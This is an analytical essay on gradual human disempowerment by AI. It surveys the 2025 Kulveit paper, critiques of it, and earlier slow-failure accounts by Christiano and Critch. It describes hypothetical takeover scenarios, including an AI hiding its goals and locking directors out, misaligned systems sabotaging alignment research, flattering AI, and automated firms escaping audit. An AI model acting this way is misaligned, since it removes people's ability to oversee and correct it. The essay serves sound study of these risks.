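# Why interest in gradual human disempowerment by AI rose in 2025

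## What gradual disempowerment means and how a rise in interest can be explained

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them, without a sudden seizure of power. A January 2025 paper named the idea and made the fullest argument for it. Writers had described slow AI catastrophes before, but most discussion of how AI could end badly had been about people using it as a weapon or AI systems seizing control. By August 2026, Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* treated gradual scenarios as a new class, large enough to deserve a general critique.

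A firm that makes kitchen appliances might give its purchasing to an AI system because the system finds cheaper steel and two rivals already have one. The firm then uses the software in hiring, first to sort applications and later to conduct interviews, until managers sign whatever list it produces. Eventually the system plans the firm's strategy too. The directors can still vote its plan down, but on the rare occasions they do, the firm loses ground to competitors whose directors did not. Nobody has broken a rule, and the AI has done what the firm asked at every step. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the British career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, has a similar story about a financial firm's trading systems and a board that defies its AI and watches the share price fall. In that story, everyone else copies the early adopters because they do well.

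One such firm would matter little, but if most firms, ministries and media companies come to rely on AI in the same way, there may be nobody left who can change direction. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, calls this systemic control loss, a world in which "no human hand holds the wheel". Bales gives two reasons to expect bad results even from very capable systems. Many of them would work for one group against another, and the competition could use up resources that everyone needs. They would also tend to pursue what is easy to measure, such as GDP, rather than what people want from it. If one group cut back on AI while others did not, it would lose to them.

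### How it differs from takeover, misuse and power concentration

Other AI risks could also arise at the appliance firm. If a manager tells the AI to break into a competitor's network, that is misuse, because a human intends the harm and uses the AI as a tool. If the purchasing system acquires a goal of its own, hides it, and uses its access to the firm's accounts to lock the directors out, that is a small AI takeover. If the founder replaces the staff with AI workers that answer only to the founder, and grows rich enough to influence the government, that is power concentration. A few humans then gain extreme power and the rest lose it, whereas in gradual disempowerment the founder loses influence too.

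*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual disempowerment as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single AI whose action leads to one defining event. This makes it hard to date, because it happens through a series of sensible decisions, whereas a takeover would, at least in principle, happen on a particular day.

These scenarios overlap more than the examples suggest. In the December 2025 post *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar reports that some people see AI takeover as a form of power concentration, and she lists gradual disempowerment among the processes that could put a few humans in charge. Bales argues that one scenario can also lead to another, because a takeover requires much less capability and ambition once AI systems run most institutions. So a person can worry about gradual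 disempowerment because it might lead to one of these other outcomes.

Speed is a poor way to tell gradual disempowerment from an AI takeover. "Gradual" means gradual compared with a takeover, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, and the whole process might take only a few years.

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* separates three meanings of "disempowerment". Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, including food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales drew these distinctions for takeover, but they also apply to gradual disempowerment, which is mainly disenfranchisement. Those who warn about it fear that incapacitation follows, but it need not. 80,000 Hours allows for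 versions that look like a utopia, in which benevolent AI systems manage a society of happy people. Whether that would count as a catastrophe is a separate dispute.

### Alignment, agents and AGI

An AI system is aligned to the degree that it does what its developers and users intend. The definition leaves open whose intentions count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research with nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies on its advisory panel, note that the word can refer to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The difference matters a great deal here. In the appliance firm the AI is aligned with its user from start to finish, and people lose control anyway. (The January 2025 paper also speaks of the alignment of economies and states, meaning how far these produce what people want.)

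An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. When a chatbot drafts a letter to a supplier, a person still decides whether to send it, but an agent can compare suppliers, place the order and file the invoice itself. Gradual disempowerment depends on this kind of delegation. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues call the outcome "passive loss of control", in which wide adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance.

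In what follows, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most economically valuable work, though definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues require performance at or above the human level on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The appliance firm can start with weaker AI than this because, as Bales observes, an AI can take over a task it does no better than a person if it is cheaper or faster.

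### Threat models and where people work

Bales defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah splits it into a development model, which describes how AGI comes about, and a risk model, which describes how AGI then leads to disaster. For gradual disempowerment, the development model can be quite ordinary (better products, more customers), and nearly all of the argument is about the risk model. People in computer security use the term more narrowly, for finding the weak points an attacker could exploit, and that use fits gradual disempowerment badly because there is no attacker.

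Bales compares the exercise to NASA's planning for a space mission. Engineers study a failure because it is plausible enough to be worth preventing, without first having to show that it will happen. Interest in a threat model can therefore grow even if estimates of its probability barely change. 80,000 Hours recommends more work on gradual disempowerment but says in the same profile that it is very uncertain how likely this outcome is.

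The choice of threat model has practical consequences, as Google DeepMind's plan of April 2025 shows. Shah and colleagues divide the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They define structural risks as harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems that no change to a single person's behaviour or a single system's alignment would have prevented. Gradual disempowerment fits this definition. They leave structural risks out of the plan, arguing that each often needs its own approach and that the remedy may be new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. They expect some of their alignment techniques to help regulators, but their research programme is about misuse and misalignment.

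80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had ranked AI risk as its top problem since 2016, and its profile of that risk mainly concerned AI systems with goals of their own. In June 2025, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and placed gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities", a list of more speculative issues. In July 2026 its website menu still had gradual disempowerment among the emerging priorities, below power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration.

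Such rankings consider how few people work on a problem as well as how probable it is. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control and only tens on many other AI risks, so one more person may make more difference in the smaller field. Funders can direct money to a field for the same reason. In a comment on Hadshar's post, a staff member at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of this work, called power concentration "virgin territory", hoped ten times as many people would work on it by 2027, and invited applications for career-change grants.

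### Three ways a condition can raise interest

A change in 2025 could have raised interest in gradual disempowerment in three ways. It could have been evidence that the scenario is more likely. It could have made a rival scenario look less likely, so that gradual disempowerment made up a larger share of the remaining worry. Or it could have made an old worry easier to see and to state. An outsider can learn much about the danger itself from the growth in interest only in the first case.

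An observation is evidence for a thesis only if it is more probable when the thesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it gives the size of the change. With *T* for the thesis and *O* for the observation:

$$\frac{P(T \mid O)}{P(\neg T \mid O)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)} \times \frac{P(O \mid T)}{P(O \mid \neg T)}$$

The odds after an observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader gives gradual disempowerment a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that large firms let AI agents approve purchases with no human check. If the reader thought this 80% probable if the thesis is true and 40% probable if it is false, the ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 9, and the estimate rises to about 18%. Suppose the news is instead that a new model writes better code, a story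 that may well get more press. If the reader thought this 95% probable if the thesis is true and 90% probable if it is false, the ratio is 1.06 and the estimate rises only to 10.5%.

Under the same rule, someone who would count fast delegation as support has to count slow delegation as evidence against. If the reader had looked into purchasing and found a human check at all the large firms, their estimate would have had to fall below 4%, using the first set of numbers.

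The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate mainly because of its denominator, the probability of seeing the evidence if the thesis is false. The thesis could be false because AI disappoints, or because AI spreads just as fast but people stay in charge. Jedlička's criticism has force in the second case. Jedlička argues that the best-known accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they leave out the strikes, laws, boycotts and changes of mind with which societies have met earlier technologies. They therefore describe a slide towards catastrophe that nobody seriously opposes. If opposition is likely to come later, we should expect roughly the same rapid adoption today whether or not the thesis is true, so the likelihood ratio for rapid adoption is close to 1. Better evidence would concern the opposition itself, such as a firm that tried to take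 a task back from its AI and could not, or a legislature that passed a limit and then dropped it under competitive pressure.

Interest in gradual disempowerment can also rise because a competing risk comes to seem less likely. Suppose someone gives takeover 10%, gradual disempowerment 5%, extreme power concentration 5%, and none of these 80%, assuming for simplicity that only one can happen. After seeing reassuring tests of AI behaviour, they lower takeover to 4%. If the six points are spread over the other outcomes in proportion, gradual disempowerment rises only from 5% to 5.3%, but its share of the total risk rises from 25% to 36%. A researcher who wants to work on the largest remaining problem could reasonably switch to it, having learned almost nothing new about it. Mowshowitz's name for it, the "Phase 2" problem, likewise presents the loss of human influence as what remains after Phase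 1, which is solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse.

Interest can rise without any new event if someone states an old worry more clearly. The June 2025 changes at 80,000 Hours include an example from a related topic. The organisation already had an article on the risk of stable totalitarianism, which by its own account covered similar ground to its new article on AI-enabled power grabs. It wrote the new one to focus on specific scenarios, and placed it near the top of the list. A name and a sequence of steps give people something to cite, dispute and fund. None of this is much evidence that the danger is real (the likelihood ratio is not much above 1), because a good writer could have produced the same text either way.

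A good argument can rightly change a reader's mind without new facts, because people do not see everything that follows from what they already believe. Interest that grows this way should not be dismissed as fashion. But it is hard to tell afterwards whether interest grew because of new evidence or a better argument. 80,000 Hours explained its broader list by writing that "as AI has advanced, more issues have come into view", which could mean either that there was new evidence or that existing evidence was better understood.

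### Several changes in one year

The rise in interest is hard to explain from dates alone, because so much changed at once. Bengio and colleagues report that between January 2025 and February 2026, AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and the coding tasks that agents could reliably finish grew from ones that take a programmer under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Models more often distinguished test settings from real use, and twelve companies published or revised their safety frameworks. Any of these changes could be matched in time to a rise in interest, and so could the general growth of attention to AI, which would have increased concern about most AI risks at the same time.

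The changes were also not independent, because better models bring more users, more delegation and bolder company plans. Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 8 and raise the reader's probability from 10% to 47%. If all three reflect the same improvement in the models, they effectively count as one observation, and the probability should rise only to 18%.

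The order of events can rule out some explanations. Bales finalised the polycrisis paper on 15 February 2025, within weeks of the January paper, which it cites. The polycrisis paper treats systemic control loss, alongside takeover, as a route to catastrophe, and nothing that happened in the spring or summer of 2025 can explain why Bales included it. For people who came to the subject later, the reasons they gave at the time are better evidence than the order of events.

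## The argument of the January 2025 paper and the first replies to it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) published *Gradual Disempowerment* on 28 January 2025. Jan Kulveit works at Charles University in Prague. David Duvenaud, another of the six authors, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic that tested models for alignment. They set out to show that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI ever seeks power and AI never improves in a sudden jump. The argument has six claims:

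1. Economies, states and cultures today broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human acts, such as voting and buying, and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both of these weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
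5. The systems influence one another, so drift in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Five days later, Kulveit gave a shorter version of the argument in a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He argued that civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful to it, and that we should expect it to serve them less once they stop being useful.

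Most of the argument rests on the difference between explicit control and implicit alignment. People exercise explicit control when they deliberately influence a system by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing one product over another. Implicit alignment requires no such intention. A government that wants more tax revenue may build schools because educated workers earn more, and the pupils benefit even if officials don't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. The claim is hard to test because every modern economy and state depends on human work, so none can serve as a comparison.

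### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at about 60% of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to describe a loop in which people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms seeking revenue make those things. A customer in a rich city can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas, most of them thinking about their own pay, keep a long supply chain going. If AI does this work for less, the people who used to do it no longer receive that money, and firms have less reason to make what those people want.

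Earlier machines did not have this effect. The authors, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, say this is because those machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. AI could take over that judgement too, and then workers would have nothing more complex to move on to.

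Several incentives would speed the change. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay human workers at least the minimum wage, make social security contributions for them and meet safety standards, but have few equivalent costs for software. A student who expects AI to do a certain job by graduation has little reason to learn it, so employers have fewer skilled people to hire and need the AI more.

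One graph in the paper shows a simplified model, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. If this is right, wages are about as likely to rise at first whether or not the paper's thesis is true, so rising wages in labour statistics would be little evidence for or against it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" applies evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas, habits and beliefs compete for hosts, and until now every host has been a person. A recipe or a way of settling disputes often spread because the people who had it did better. Harmful ideologies spread too, but their spread was limited because a community ruined by its beliefs tended to lose out to others. AI systems that write, recommend and read one another's work could sustain an idea without a human community that holds it, which would remove that limit.

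Their example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and these texts became part of the training data of later models. Users could then get similar behaviour from other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. It is also a weak example of culture that can do without people, because people did most of the spreading themselves, finding it entertaining.

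The paper argues that rulers have depended on their populations for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted a motivated army and a productive workforce had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Police and soldiers could refuse orders, and as a last resort the population could revolt. If the state gets its revenue from the profits of AI companies, and AI systems monitor the streets and draft the laws, the government loses many of its reasons to keep citizens content.

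The nearest thing to a test case is the rentier state, political scientists' term for a country that depends more on outside income, such as oil revenue, than on its citizens. Its government can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. This is decent evidence that a state that needs its people less can ignore them. But oil money mostly helped human rulers keep power rather than taking it from them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter a great deal.

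### Why one system may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence markets, states and culture have on one another can just as easily do harm as good. They are answering the obvious objection that states regulate markets, voters discipline states, and culture influences both. One example of harm is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its profits to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

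The paper's main example is redistribution. If AI replaces most workers, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would address poverty, but citizens would then depend on the government for money, while the government would no longer depend on their earnings. People could no longer demand representation in return for paying taxes. The state would gain this economic leverage over its citizens just when it also needed fewer of them as soldiers and officials. People could try to protect themselves by making the state more democratic, but policy would then depend more on public opinion, which AI would increasingly shape. Kulveit's follow-up post calls this a shell game because people who work on one system tend to assume that the hard part will happen in another.

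In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud described another drawback of relying on public payments. People who create their own wealth lose little when a neighbour succeeds, but when everyone lives on shares of a fixed budget, each group has a reason to argue that the others deserve less, and the government has to judge whose way of life to fund. Duvenaud granted that the argument is weaker if people can persuade the government to enlarge the budget.

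The redistribution example shows how dependence could reverse, but it assumes annual payments that a government can stop. A state could instead give people capital once and require them to live off the returns. That would make them less dependent on the state, though they would still need it to enforce their ownership.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of wealth and of decisions shrinks. For example, if the economy grew tenfold while the share of income going to people fell from 100% to 30%, people's income would triple, but most of the economy would no longer serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and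 can share their work more widely than before, but whose cultures are marginal within modern states.

In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Suppose a household in the example used to spend 30% of its income on land, energy and food. If its income triples but AI companies bid up the price of these basics tenfold, the same basics now cost its entire income. Duvenaud expects the comfortable phase to come first and perhaps to last a long time. He expects real competition for land or power to start only after the machine economy has doubled many times.

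Even a large loss of influence might be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or permanently damage civilisation, calls the disempowerment of surviving humans permanent only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. More automation does not show that either has happened, because people often delegate a task but keep the ability to change the rules.

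The authors wanted researchers to measure the process, and proposed indicators for each system:

| System | Proposed measurements |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; how much AI systems spend without supervision; how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
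| Culture | How much widely consumed content people make and how much AI makes; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how well AI can move people emotionally, write persuasively and create ideologies |
| State | How complex legislation is; what part AI plays in legal processes, policy and security; how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes |
| Links between systems | AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation; early signs of harmful feedback loops |

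Several of these figures would be hard to interpret. If an AI proposes all of a company's suppliers, the figure may be the same whether the managers study its proposals or sign them unread. Kulveit and colleagues list among their open questions how to tell useful assistance from a loss of influence.

The paper contains none of these measurements, nor any new data on AI. Its case consists of reasoning, national accounts, historical analogies and earlier scholarship, including Paul Christiano's and Andrew Critch's accounts of slow failure. A July 2025 version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. The evidence could therefore justify taking the mechanism seriously, but not assigning it a confident probability. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the chance of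 losing much of what humanity values by 2100 was 70–80%, a personal judgement that does not follow from the six claims.

Some later researchers have used the paper as a starting point for measuring disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, connects its own measure to the 2025 argument and adds an intermediate stage, in which people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win because they are faster, and their work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone, the drift toward disempowerment can begin while every team still includes a person.

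### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford non-profit Forethought who has written about AI-enabled coups, accepted much of the paper's account of how ordinary people could lose influence. But he did not see why all humans would lose it unless AI was misaligned. He argued that workers would lose their wages, but if AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems did earn wages, competition between systems that anyone can copy would push those wages down towards the cost of computing power, and governments could tax the rest. People with money would still decide which culture to pay for.

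According to the paper's own figures, American consumers spend more than total labour income, so part of their spending must already come from other sources, such as returns on capital and public benefits. A fall in the labour share to zero would ruin people who live on wages, but it would not necessarily end human demand.

Davidson then considered the perhaps few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, they can have truthful advisers far cleverer than themselves. They also have strong reasons to keep their power and few rivals to negotiate with. Davidson found it hard to see how competition would disempower them too, and guessed that all humans losing power despite aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

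In reply, Kulveit asked what Davidson meant by alignment. If it means that an AI does roughly what its developer wants, he argued, most powerful AI systems will be loyal to the companies and governments that build them. An institution's interests can differ from those of its nominal head, and he gave the example of HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority. Monarchs once decided what customs duties to levy and how to spend the money. The authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say over taxes or spending.

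Davidson asked why a president or chief executive would let an AI serve the institution rather than them. A partial answer comes from a separate online discussion of the paper, in which one of its authors argued that leaders already serve their institutions: they receive status and money, and in return mostly do what keeps the institution going, often without noticing. This is a fair description of many organisations, but it is less clear that it would hold if a leader could replace the entire staff with obedient AI. Institutions are now independent of their leaders partly because leaders depend on other people.

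The authors had a stronger point about property. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but people who live entirely on investments cannot, so they depend on the state to keep protecting their ownership. Duvenaud reminded Wiblin that the English aristocracy had land and political connections when the Industrial Revolution began and still missed most of the new wealth. But that wealth went to other people, as did most of the power that kings lost. One participant in the online discussion objected that Charles I was beheaded and James II lost his throne, which looks more like a takeover than a slow handover. This history gives owners of capital good reason to worry about keeping what they have, but it does not show that they would lose it to AI rather than to other people. Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep a small income from the machine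 economy forever.

Davidson also tried to build a better version of the argument, in which about twenty leading AI companies compete, as do several blocs of countries. Their AI does not seek power, but does not fully serve its users either. Customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them where this is leading, and those who profit adopt beliefs that justify what they do. People who see the problem use AI less eagerly, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this version more convincing than expected, but still less likely than a takeover.

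This scenario requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for a long time, and Davidson doubted that it would. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment research. Fairly well-aligned systems would improve alignment further, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work, which would bring back the familiar takeover problem. A possible reply is that commercial pressure may keep alignment mediocre even when better methods exist, because the safer product costs more or is less pleasant to use. The January paper does not develop that reply. It gives detailed reasons why rulers could start to ignore their citizens, but very few reasons why the rulers themselves would lose control.

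### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a related objection on the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate took place. He argued that people with capable and loyal AI could ask it where a change in their company or government would lead, and would choose something else if it predicted that they would lose all power. He expected shareholders, board members and politicians to ask out of self-interest. Duvenaud acknowledged that the paper had not dealt with this directly.

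The authors questioned whether the adviser would be on the user's side. A government official's AI might confirm that people were losing control and then refuse to help with any reform that threatened the government, since other government systems would be watching it. They also doubted there would be time to use its advice. If AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that gives its human members days to deliberate may lose to one that does not. Even someone with good advice may be unable to escape a race on their own. Duvenaud thought the outcome would depend on how hard it was to coordinate. If half of all governments signed a treaty to limit delegation and the other half refused, the race would continue even if everyone was well informed.

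One co-author illustrated the problem with two groups, A and B. The people in A tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The people in B do the same but insist on staying in charge. The co-author predicted that if the stronger group survives, it will be A, and its people will no longer be in control.

Greenblatt thought this overstated B's disadvantage. If alignment is solved, B's AI can do everything A's does and let the people of B decide later what to do with the resources. Keeping those people alive would be cheap, since food for all of humanity costs about 1% of GDP today. B would then win about half the time.

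For the case in which alignment is not solved, Greenblatt made a rough calculation. B's starting position is anything from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every value equally likely, and whoever is ahead at the end takes everything. B pauses for a month to work on alignment and has a 50% chance of success. To win, it needs to have started more than a month ahead, which is true in two months of the six-month range:

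$$P(\text{B wins with aligned AI}) = \frac{2}{6} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$$

This is a third of B's original chance, which is a serious loss. But the cause is misaligned AI, and B pauses only once.

The disagreement is largely about whether human control sets a group back once or repeatedly. If it shrinks a group by 5% relative to its rivals a single time, the group keeps 95% of its relative size. If it does so every year, after fifty years the group has 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, of the relative size it would otherwise have had. The 5% is invented, but neither side had a better figure. Greenblatt expected the disadvantage to be temporary, because AI would eventually be good enough to act for people without constant checks. The author who proposed the two groups expected that verifying an AI's loyalty would always take substantial resources, and that those who skipped the checks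 would always have an advantage.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates that represent people faithfully, so they agree with Greenblatt that such advisers would help. But the objection does show that disempowerment does not follow from competition alone. They must also show that human control carries a lasting penalty, or explain why powerful people would not have trustworthy advisers.

### Competition and the need for collusion

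In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen called the paper "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" but was far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. With or without AI, he argued, a single person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, and people are protected because societies rarely unite in this way. Developers were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very small sums, so Cowen expected AI to have many owners who would check one another, and he thought American and Chinese AI systems were unlikely to collude. In his view, the paper contained no real argument that a critical mass of AI systems would collude against humans, and a serious attempt to model this would suggest the opposite.

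The paper's mechanism does not require AI systems to cooperate, so this objection would be stronger against a theory in which they unite against humanity. The paper gives rivalry between countries as one of the main reasons governments would hand military and economic decisions to AI. Having many owners would protect people against a single dominant AI company, but it might not help if every owner had the same reason to stop employing people.

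Cowen's question about control is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe present institutions as "fairly aligned" but have no measure of how aligned they are. They need only the modest claim that institutions' dependence on people prevents some of the worst outcomes, which history supports reasonably well. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different problem. If institutions already serve people badly, they may be unable to recognise further drift or organise a response, and any policy that relies on them could fail too.

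### Would people let it happen?

In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička complains that nobody in these scenarios resists much. He traces the omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Jedlička prefers to think of an invention as opening a door that people must still decide to walk through.

Some mechanisms in the critique work through people's beliefs. If depositors think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to replace them may pass laws or revolt well before it can, and their reaction could prevent the disempowerment they expected. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", because the expectation of a technological turning point changes society before the technology arrives.

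People would also organise for and against AI. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička imagines a movement against AI facing a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on it. The same technology could also have different effects in the European Union, which has a tradition of job protection and social security, and in China, where the Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. But Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and allows that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

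The critique is right that the paper treats resistance mainly as something that AI will defeat. The authors propose laws and taxes that could slow the process, but they only briefly discuss whether frightened voters would demand them. They do have a good reply about strikes and revolts, arguing that these work because employers and governments need people. A screenwriters' strike hurts a studio that cannot get scripts elsewhere, but it would hurt much less once AI could write scripts that audiences liked equally well. They also expect AI-assisted surveillance to stop many protests before they grow. Duvenaud told Wiblin that a state in which 30% or 40% of people had the time to protest all day might restrict protest just to avoid collapse.

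Timing matters more than either side acknowledges, because resistance is most likely to succeed while the people who resist are still hard to replace. Jedlička's examples give good reason to expect some early resistance, since workers often object to a machine long before it can do everything they do. The examples are weaker evidence about a later period in which a government no longer needs its workers. The paper also predicts that countries that limit AI will fall behind those that do not, but cautious countries might accept the gap if it is small.

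### Which steps survive

None of the critics refutes the claim that people get better treatment from institutions that need them, and Davidson accepts its consequence for most citizens. The danger to people who own little is therefore well argued, provided that AI can replace nearly all human work, a forecast that the paper mostly assumes.

The paper supports only a weaker form of its claim about mutual reinforcement, which is that harmful feedback is possible. Economic power can corrupt politics, but governments can also break up companies. One would need to know how strong each kind of feedback is to say that the harmful kind would outweigh the helpful kind.

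The last claim, that humanity as a whole would lose power for good, is the least secure. Most of the historical cases involve some humans losing power to others. The argument for a world that no human controls also depends on imperfectly aligned AI, or on competition so severe that even the winners have to give up control. It also requires a reason why nobody could ever reverse the change. Duvenaud himself did not think the slow process would necessarily run to its end. He told Wiblin that the most likely future was one in which society moves some way along this path and then either gets alignment wrong or suffers a much faster takeover.

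## What the 2025 argument added to earlier accounts of slow failure

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged that others had described the danger before them. Near the end of their paper, in a survey of earlier work, they quote a 2023 scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell about automated companies that stop needing people, and say it "matches ours". In their conclusion, they describe the paper as generalising what others had argued about single systems. The earlier accounts of slow failure, mostly from 2019 to 2021, describe an AI catastrophe that arrives through many ordinary uses of AI rather than one takeover. New ideas can therefore explain the interest of 2025 only if the paper went beyond these accounts.

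### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wanted to replace the stock image of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. He began by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants can't work by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.

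Institutions already tend to pursue whatever they can measure. Christiano expected machine learning to make this much worse, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the one that scores best. People would try to direct it with measurable proxies for what they want, and for a while the proxies would work. A company's profit, for example, roughly tracks its value to customers until manipulating customers and capturing regulators become the easiest ways to raise it. A police force that has to reduce complaints can prevent crime, but it can also suppress the complaints. Investors who want to use their money to change the world might end up with advisers who only convince them that they have changed it.

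People would notice problems and fix them, perhaps with a better measure or a ban on the worst abuses. Eventually the system would be too complex for people to fix unaided, so they would give that job to AI as well, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable. Human reasoning about what kind of future to build now has real influence over where society goes, but that influence would steadily shrink.

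Christiano doubted there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer, and educated observers would disagree about whether the situation was good or bad. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and wrote a second part about AI systems that seek influence for themselves and cause a sudden collapse.

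Much of this resembles the 2025 paper, but Christiano was describing what would happen if people failed at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if each AI does what its operators ask.

Christiano also didn't think the slow part would last. Carl Shulman, a researcher, complained in a comment that the post's wording hid the fact that AI systems would end up commanding the armed forces. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps after about a year, and conceded that the first part of the post was misleading about this. He had focused on the slow period because it was the last chance to prevent the disaster. Another commenter quoted a later remark in which he called misaligned power-seeking the main way the problem gets locked in. The slow failure he described in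 2019 is therefore mostly a prelude to takeover, whereas the 2025 paper describes a loss of control that could be permanent even without a takeover.

Christiano said in the post that none of its concerns were new. Wei Dai, a commenter, worried that describing them so vividly might lead readers to remember that one story and think of it as the main risk from AI.

### The production web

On 31 March 2021, the mathematician Andrew Critch posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors and none dominates. The post's main story is about what Critch calls the production web.

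Competing technology firms sell software that reads a company's cash flows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff itself, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in sectors such as construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another because they can close deals faster, until as a group they can build almost anything without outside input. Their human employees leave with generous retirement packages, and ordinary people get many cheap goods.

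The companies then stop using human-run banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the records they need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. Nobody can make a legal case, because the antitrust test is whether consumers are better off, and they are. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies no longer have a reason to appease people, and gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need but machines don't.

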